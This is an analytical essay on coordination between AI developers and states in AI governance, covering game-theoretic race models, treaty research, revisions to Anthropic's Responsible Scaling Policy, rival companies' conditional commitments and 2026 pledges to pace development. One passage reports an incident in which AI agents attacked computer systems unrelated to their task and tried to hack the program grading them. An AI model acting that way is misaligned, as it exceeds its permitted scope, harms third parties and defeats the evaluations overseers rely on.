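# Realistic Assumptions about Coordination between States and Companies in AI Governance Plans

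## What a governance plan assumes about cooperation

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and agreements that companies and governments use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies training AI models at or near the highest capability, and the danger that their systems will cause harm on a very large scale. Proposals range from one company's promise to hold back a risky model to a treaty binding every state. Some would have developers pace their work, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Others call for a pause, which means halting some or all frontier development for a set time or until a condition is met.

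Few of these proposals do much good if only one party follows them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why. A careful developer pays for extra testing and may lose the advantages of arriving first, while much of the harm from a careless system falls on people who neither made nor bought it. Customers, courts and regulators put only weak pressure on developers to be careful, because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and a big enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. A developer with a rival close behind therefore has reason to spend less on safety than it would alone, and its rival has reason to cut back in response. This argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit is open to doubt, since late entrants to a market often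 do well.

Law has so far done little to fill the gap. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most efforts to manage the risks remained voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions were starting to require some of these practices by law.

Every governance plan depends on a coordination assumption about who will cooperate, for how long and under what checks. This assumption is often unwritten, but readers can identify it by asking four questions.

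1. Who must agree?
2. How would anyone see whether they are complying? (Verification.)
3. What happens to a party that defects, meaning one that breaks the agreement while others keep it, or to one that never joins? (Enforcement.)
4. What powers does the plan create, and who holds them?

### Two developers

A simple game shows how much the answers matter. Developers A and B each choose to pace or race without knowing what the other will choose. These are A's payoffs, on an arbitrary scale; B's are symmetric.

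| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

If two sides both pace themselves, they have time to make their systems safe and neither loses ground. If both race, they take more risk and neither gains on the other. If only one races, it takes the lead but creates some danger, and the other falls behind and faces that danger anyway.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. Pacing is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pacing is better only if 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, so A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will pace. Below that, A should race, even though A would most like both to pace. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both developers pace and one where both race. In either,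 neither developer gains by changing course alone.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Pacing could beat that only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both developers race and get 2 each, though both would get 4 by pacing. In a single round, trust does not help, because a developer certain that its rival will pace still does best by racing.

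Much of the disagreement about whether AI rivals can cooperate is about that one cell, the payoff for racing while the other side holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) puts it nearer to 3. The paper argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous even for the winner that each state would rather hold back if the other did. It calls this a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. People who expect the winner to survive and take everything put the payoff nearer to 5.

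Askell and colleagues use a general version of this table to identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, the *p* above. The others concern the four payoffs: a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss to a party that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from exploiting another party's restraint, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. In the stag hunt above, changing any one payoff by a single point in the helpful direction cuts the required confidence from two-thirds to one-half. A one-point fine on the lone racer would have this effect, as would a one-point insurance payment to the lone pacer.

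Trust is also self-reinforcing. A developer that shows it is holding back gives its rival more reason to do the same, and one that shows it isn't gives its rival less. If public pledges to slow down, like those of September 2026, have any effect, it is on *p*.

Talk may not be enough. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's self-policing body, with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. The nuclear body has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator with real sanctions backs it. They also warn that their binary choice between cooperating and defecting is a simplification. Developers can invest in safety to any degree, may underinvest unintentionally, and may honestly disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement.

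### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Most plans involve more than two parties. Suppose a developer faces several rivals, and that one of them racing is enough to leave anyone who paces with a payoff of 0. To choose pacing, the developer must still be two-thirds sure, but now that every rival will pace. If each rival decides independently, three rivals must each be about 87% reliable, and nine must each be about 96% reliable. If each is 90% reliable, the chance that all of them pace is 73% with three rivals, which is high enough, but only 39% with nine, which makes racing the sensible choice.

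The assumption that rivals decide independently is a strong one. They watch one another and may answer to the same government, so their choices will tend to move together. A single rumour could lead all of them to stop cooperating, though a shared regulator could also keep them all cooperating.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) raises a similar worry in a different way. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success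 is as bad as a disaster. The teams cannot make agreements, so each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

For example, if enmity is 1 and μ is 2, the formulas give the following risk of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

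The danger increases with the number of teams and with how much they know about capabilities, both their own and their rivals'. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes greater risks.

Both results have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks and more competitors make a weak team less likely to win. When both enmity and μ are low, making all capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

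In this model, the harmful information is knowledge of who is ahead. Inspections are meant to check whether a team is keeping an agreement, and the model includes no agreements, so the finding about information does not directly count against plans that rely on rivals inspecting each other. In practice, though, an inspection thorough enough to show whether a team is complying may well also reveal how far ahead or behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues also recognize that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

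States differ from evenly matched teams because one is usually ahead and knows it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends mostly on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. If the perceived cost is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest, and trust hardly matters. If it is low and the states are almost level, both race. Between these two cases, they face the stag hunt.

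They also find a situation in which the frontrunner prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, because the frontrunner's caution gives the laggard its best chance of overtaking. The table for A and B cannot show this because its two players are alike. The laggard may therefore be the harder party to bring into an agreement.

As evidence that the perceived cost is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, government actions and opinion polls, while granting that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Polls are a weak guide to what the leaders of a great power would trade for supremacy. In the model, states also race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, so progress that makes the danger clearer can also encourage racing by making superintelligence seem within reach.

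### Depth and membership in treaties

International treaties provide the longest record of rivals binding themselves with no higher authority over them, and at first the record looks encouraging. States mostly keep the treaties they sign, and punishment is rarely involved. One group of scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, concluded that breaches come mainly from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that help and consultation address them better than threats do.

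Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties, but argue that high compliance may mean only that a treaty requires little. They compare judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may play as cleanly as before because it has switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states avoid treaties they expect to break.

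They measure difficulty by depth, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. To show why deeper treaties are harder to sustain, they use the example of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% if left alone. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to keep both to a 5% cut. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment must last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. By this reasoning, a company's perfect record of following a safety framework it wrote for itself is poor evidence that it would keep to a pause.

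Treaties also face a trade-off between how much they require and how many countries join. No outside authority compels states to comply, so a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analysed such treaties with two models. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved more generally that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. That number depends on the problem, and it can include nearly all the world's countries only when the total gains from cooperation are small.

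Suppose, using Barrett's payoff formula, that a country's restraint lowers its own payoff by 5 and adds 2 to every country's payoff, including its own. If three countries take part, each gains 1. If one then leaves, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 1. Knowing this, each country stays. If nine countries take part, each gains 13. But if one leaves, the other eight still gain 11 each by continuing, so no country would believe their threat to stop. The country that leaves gets 16 instead of 13, so each of the nine has an incentive to leave.

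Barrett concludes that the real obstacle to cooperation is free-riding by countries that stay out of a treaty. A treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, because cheating harms the other members no more than leaving does. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted members' trade with non-members, and nearly every country joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such trade restrictions.

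Later models are less bleak. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) surveys them. In a standard version, at most three countries take part, but the coalition can be larger if countries also invest in technology and choose how long their agreement lasts. In the model from *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition can start small and grow, and broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave the parties better off than narrow, deep ones.

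Pacing AI development may differ from the problem Barrett's countries face, in which each country's restraint helps a little whatever the others do. In the stag hunt above, a developer whose rival has started racing gets 2 by racing too and 0 by continuing to hold back. The threat to stop cooperating is then entirely credible, so a large agreement could sustain itself where a climate treaty would not. But the agreement would be fragile, because a single defection, or a false report of one, would end it.

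How quickly a breach is discovered matters for the same reason. Harstad points out that a country that breaks an agreement can expect the others to keep complying until they notice. In AI, that delay adds to the lead, measured in months of progress, that the defecting developer or country has over its nearest rival. According to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, other fields have matched their checks to the kind of harm a breach does. Under trade rules, the injured state has to bring a claim. Human rights treaties rely on reports and complaints, because one state's breach does little direct harm to the others. Disarmament treaties use independent inspection, because a single state can defeat the treaty's purpose for everyone. A pacing agreement between frontier developers looks most like a disarmament treaty.

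### Infeasible or undesirable

Critics of ambitious plans often conflate infeasibility with undesirability, but the two objections need separate answers. A plan is infeasible if the parties could not establish or maintain it, and undesirable if they should not do so even if they could.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. Roussel and colleagues report polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should build it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but also that most critics attacked the idea as unworkable. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. This is a serious objection to a halt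 by the United States alone, but it shows only that a joint halt would need China's agreement.

The freedom objection to a plan's desirability is that the powers needed to enforce the plan would endanger liberty more than the plan protects it. In the extreme case, described in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a single worldwide AI project would end the race but could also give whoever ran it permanent and even totalitarian control of the technology.

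Calling an outcome "infeasible" can mean that it is impossible or that it is less likely for now. Philosophers who write about political feasibility link the first meaning to hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, and the second to soft constraints, such as hostile public opinion, missing institutions or a shortage of money, which people can work on. On one common account, an outcome's feasibility depends on how likely the people concerned would be to achieve it if they tried, so it is not infeasible merely because they don't want to try.

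In AI, a ban on some kind of training would face something close to a hard limit if the training left no trace that an outsider could detect, at least until somebody invented a new instrument. The lack of an inspectorate, the wording of a competition statute, the current political mood in a government and the strength of a treaty's penalties are all soft limits. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues which found that treaties outside trade and finance have often fallen short of their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms are the main adjustable feature that could make them work better.

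Soft constraints can still be hard to change, and a plan that has to work within two years must treat some of them as fixed. Distrust is unusual because it can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, so a general belief that rivals will race is enough to make them race. Confidently forecasting that "they will never agree" therefore makes agreement less likely. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same forecast makes no difference because they would have raced anyway.

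### Does AI meet every condition for failure?

Dasdan's paper, which first appeared in 2025 and which Dasdan revised in November 2026, makes the bleakest case. It sets AI beside the failure of working hours to fall as productivity rose, and argues that both meet five conditions for what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy:

- several independent actors make their own choices;
- each chooses between restraint and advantage, and seeking advantage harms the others;
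- seeking advantage pays more whatever the others do (dominance);
- everyone would be better off if all held back than if none did;
- serious barriers stand in the way of enforcement.

Dasdan proves that if racing is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, and all would be better off if all held back, then everyone racing is the only equilibrium of a single round. The proof is sound and computer-checked, but it does not establish whether AI development meets those conditions.

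The claim that there are several actors whose choices affect one another is largely uncontroversial, although Dasdan counts universities, open-source communities and states alongside the few frontier developers, and pacing comes in degrees. The claim of dominance is more doubtful. Dasdan argues that a developer gains a decisive advantage by racing when its rivals hold back, and faces elimination if it holds back while they race. In the table for A and B, that amounts to asserting that the lone racer gets 5. Dasdan offers no model of AI payoffs to support this figure, and acknowledges in the revised paper that the condition is "argued, not derived" and that the problem may turn out to be a stag hunt.

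The case for a shared benefit from restraint is weakest for a developer that expects to win and is not much worried about disaster. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would reach the winner too, that nobody knows beforehand who will win, and that leads may not last. These are good replies, but they also weaken the claim that racing is the dominant strategy. The more a catastrophe would hurt the winner, the less racing alone is worth, and the further that payoff falls from 5 towards 3. Dominance and a shared benefit from restraint can hold together only if a lone racer runs much less risk than two racers do. That is possible, since a developer with a comfortable lead has room to take some care, but it still has to be shown.

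Dasdan rates the barriers to enforcement as extreme, while accepting that large-scale training depends on specialised chips and data centres that outsiders can partly observe. The rating is one input to a "Tragedy Index" on which AI scores 3,981, against 1,000 each for climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry. The score averages Dasdan's own grades on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, so it measures one person's judgement. The score also does not depend on whether defection is a dominant strategy, meaning each party's best choice whatever the others do. Bank runs score 1,000 although depositors have reason to run only if they expect others to, and deposit insurance removes that reason for deposits up to the insured limit.

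The paper's most useful result for a planner is that even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if it is played repeatedly. Suppose rivals pace until they detect a breach and then race for ever. In the harsher version of the game, a developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every round after its rivals find out. If they are certain to find out, the agreement holds as long as each developer gives the next round at least a third of the weight it gives the present one. If they catch only one breach in ten, that weight must be at least five-sixths, so better verification lets the agreement hold among less patient developers.

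The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would trigger the punishment when nobody was at fault. It also holds only if there is a next round. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. The main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If it could put one developer too far ahead to catch before its rivals noticed the breach, the threat to start racing again would not deter anyone.

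## One company promises to hold back

In the simplest plan, called an if-then commitment, a single developer names the dangerous abilities it is worried about, says which safeguards each one calls for, and promises to stop if a model gains an ability before the safeguards are ready. The commitment needs no treaty, law or consent from rivals, and a company can adopt or drop it whenever it likes.

### How an if-then commitment works

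Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

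Each level had two sets of safeguards. The first set covered the danger of merely possessing the model, and consisted mainly of security against theft. Anthropic had to have these safeguards in place before it trained a level 3 model. The second set covered release. For example, before Anthropic could release a level 3 model, experts had to spend dozens of hours on each topic trying, and failing, to get seriously dangerous help from it.

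Developers can't measure a model's abilities continuously during training, so they might overshoot a threshold without noticing. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. It aimed to set its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the danger point. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the danger point.

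Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious. Otherwise it would have to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the threshold that the test was meant to warn about, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

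Only Anthropic had to agree to the policy, and it ran the tests and judged the results itself. A breach would do some damage to its reputation and perhaps lead some staff to leave, but no outsider could penalise it under the policy. Its board could also amend the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission. The plan gave nobody new power over anyone else, so the freedom objection hardly applies.

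The plan needed only one party at the start, but it would depend on many by the time the promise became hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped rivals would copy the policy and governments would turn it into law. It had also expected that one company might not be able to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone, and had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help.

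### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but even then it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

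The exception had grown by the last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The main text still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But under a footnote, if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

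Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections, but it turned strong defences against theft by states, which it had previously required of itself at higher levels, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

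Two promises to delay remain, both for models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do.

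The table shows what Anthropic had promised to do if its safeguards were not ready for such a model and it could find no adequate stopgap.

| Situation | 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, unless it invokes the footnote | No promise to delay |
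| Anthropic cannot tell what rivals are doing | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last row may matter most. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals fell short, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals' safeguards are strong or Anthropic has a clear lead. Uncertainty, which used to count in favour of stopping, now counts in favour of carrying on, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine" which situation it is in.

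Anthropic replaced the old promise with more duties to explain itself. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but need not meet. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

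In April 2026, Anthropic softened the change slightly by adding to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other situations too. The policy's change log describes the April edits as mostly clarifications.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

The main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

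This argument holds only if rivals are unlikely to slow down in response and the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. The second condition is awkward because any developer can believe it about itself. If five companies each think they are the most careful, all five have a reason to keep going. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome, before any actual pause had tested it.

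Anthropic's other reasons were practical. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for a company to build alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

The thresholds had also proved vague. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic said it had applied the stricter safeguards anyway. If a developer with full access to its own model can't tell whether the model has crossed a threshold, an inspector will struggle too, which is a problem for any law or treaty that uses the same kind of threshold.

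Williams and Freund add another reason: under the old policy, Anthropic had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

### Other promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, provided that project was safety-conscious and shared its values. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would turn a race into a joint effort at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive to conclude that its rival doesn't share its values.

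OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, works in the opposite direction in one clause, which says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. These are real limits, but if several companies have clauses like this, they could all loosen their rules after one careless release.

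Google DeepMind was the vaguest. In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but did not specify how many others would have to do so or how similar the safeguards would have to be.

Conditional promises suit the stag hunt described earlier, but they don't help two racing companies start pacing. Suppose A and B each promise to pace once they have strong evidence that the other is pacing. If both are already pacing, they continue, but if both are racing, neither sees the evidence it is waiting for, and both keep racing without breaking their promises. Requiring strong evidence is also probably stricter than necessary. With the payoffs used earlier, A should pace once it is two-thirds sure that B will pace, which is well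 short of what most people would call strong evidence.

### How well companies have kept their commitments

The closest thing to a track record is how well companies have kept two sets of voluntary commitments to governments. Sixteen companies eventually signed up to eight commitments that the White House announced in 2023, on matters such as testing, security and reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

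A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. So we can't tell from the study how many companies broke their word. It does show that outsiders mostly had no way to check whether companies kept the commitment that matters most if someone tries to steal a dangerous model.

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, companies went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They made no exception for cases where rivals were careless, so the promise is hard to reconcile with the conditions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since attached to their own commitments.

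*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of the resulting frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the written plans, not what companies did with them, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score badly.

### Broken promise or honest terms?

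Many people who had followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Anthropic had encouraged that view in its 2023 announcement, where it wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" whenever safety work fell too far behind.

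Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic did give that warning, but the broad version first appeared in a footnote to the policy's second edition, in October 2024, so people who relied on the 2023 text have a fair complaint.

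Williams and Freund initially opposed the change but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind; keep the promise and later use the footnote, which would tempt it to understate its own share of the risk; or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

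The exception for rivals widened as the promise came closer to requiring a sacrifice. It first covered a rogue state on the brink of causing catastrophe, then any careless competitor, and finally the normal case. This pattern is worrying, and a pessimist could conclude from it that unilateral restraint cannot last. But it shows only that one company would not stay bound to an open-ended pause. Anthropic did take on the burden of the level 3 safeguards without waiting for others to match them.

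On a kinder reading, Anthropic has now stated the terms on which it would hold back. This is more useful to a rival or a regulator than a promise nobody believes, because a rival that wants a slowdown now knows what evidence to produce. But the terms are only useful if others can check them, and under the current policy Anthropic judges its rivals' safeguards, its own lead and most of its own performance.

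Companies can also hold back without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as a delay to the model's release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described it as a delay to its training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could last longer if safety work was not far enough along by January. In the same month, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". So a company that rejects a pause may still delay for some weeks, at a time and for a length it chooses, because that is much easier to accept than a halt with no end date.

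### When a government halts one company

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night.

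The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026), so early accounts relied heavily on Anthropic's statement. But a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *United States Government adopted export control directive*, 2026).

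The episode shows that enforcement against a single American developer can be very fast. Within hours of one letter, and without a new statute, all users lost access to two leading models. But the letter restricted access and did not order the developer to stop training, so it is weak evidence about whether a government could enforce a pause in development.

The case also shows how little a halt at one company may achieve. Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites Anthropic's statement that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. If the statement was true, the order took a product off the market without removing the hazard.

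Nobody told the rivals to stop, so Amir goes too far in treating this as evidence that the world has lost the power to stop AI's advance. An order to one developer puts it in the position of the lone pacer in the earlier game. If every American frontier developer had received the same letter on the same day, none would have lost ground to another, although their Chinese competitors would have gained on them all.

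## Rival companies agree to slow down

Between July and December 2026, the heads of several leading developers publicly supported slowing down together, and a few companies took small steps towards it. A joint slowdown needs the consent of only a handful of companies, but they are direct competitors, and each has to believe that the others will follow through.

### A staff letter and a chief executive's essay

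In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

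The signatories asked for the means to slow down but left open whether and when anyone should use them, so people who disagreed about timing could all sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two developers who would each prefer a joint slowdown may still both race if neither knows what the other wants.

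On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm could take over the entire internet.

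Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A developer gives outside inspectors ongoing, employee-like access | That developer's |
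| Coordination among democracies | Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The developers', with government support where the law is an obstacle |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China | The governments' on both sides |

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei said that the steps need not come strictly in order and that some might be much harder than others. The first step would place inspectors inside companies for verification, but would not by itself slow development. The second and third steps would limit speed, and Anthropic can't take them alone.

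Within hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction. They and Amodei led four of the companies that would have to consent to the second step. Few people would have predicted their agreement a year earlier.

In the stag hunt described at the start, though, a pledge to pace is weak evidence that a developer will do so. A developer that secretly intends to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races, so it too wants its rival to expect it to slow down. Honest and dishonest developers would therefore make the same pledge. A developer also gives up nothing by endorsing a direction. A rival would learn more from an act that a developer planning to race would be reluctant to copy.

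### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the executives who met Trump beforehand.

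The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, although Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) carried the description "morally binding". It has four layers:

1. safety controls on frontier models;
2. monitoring inside the company;
3. independent audits;
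4. oversight by the company's board.

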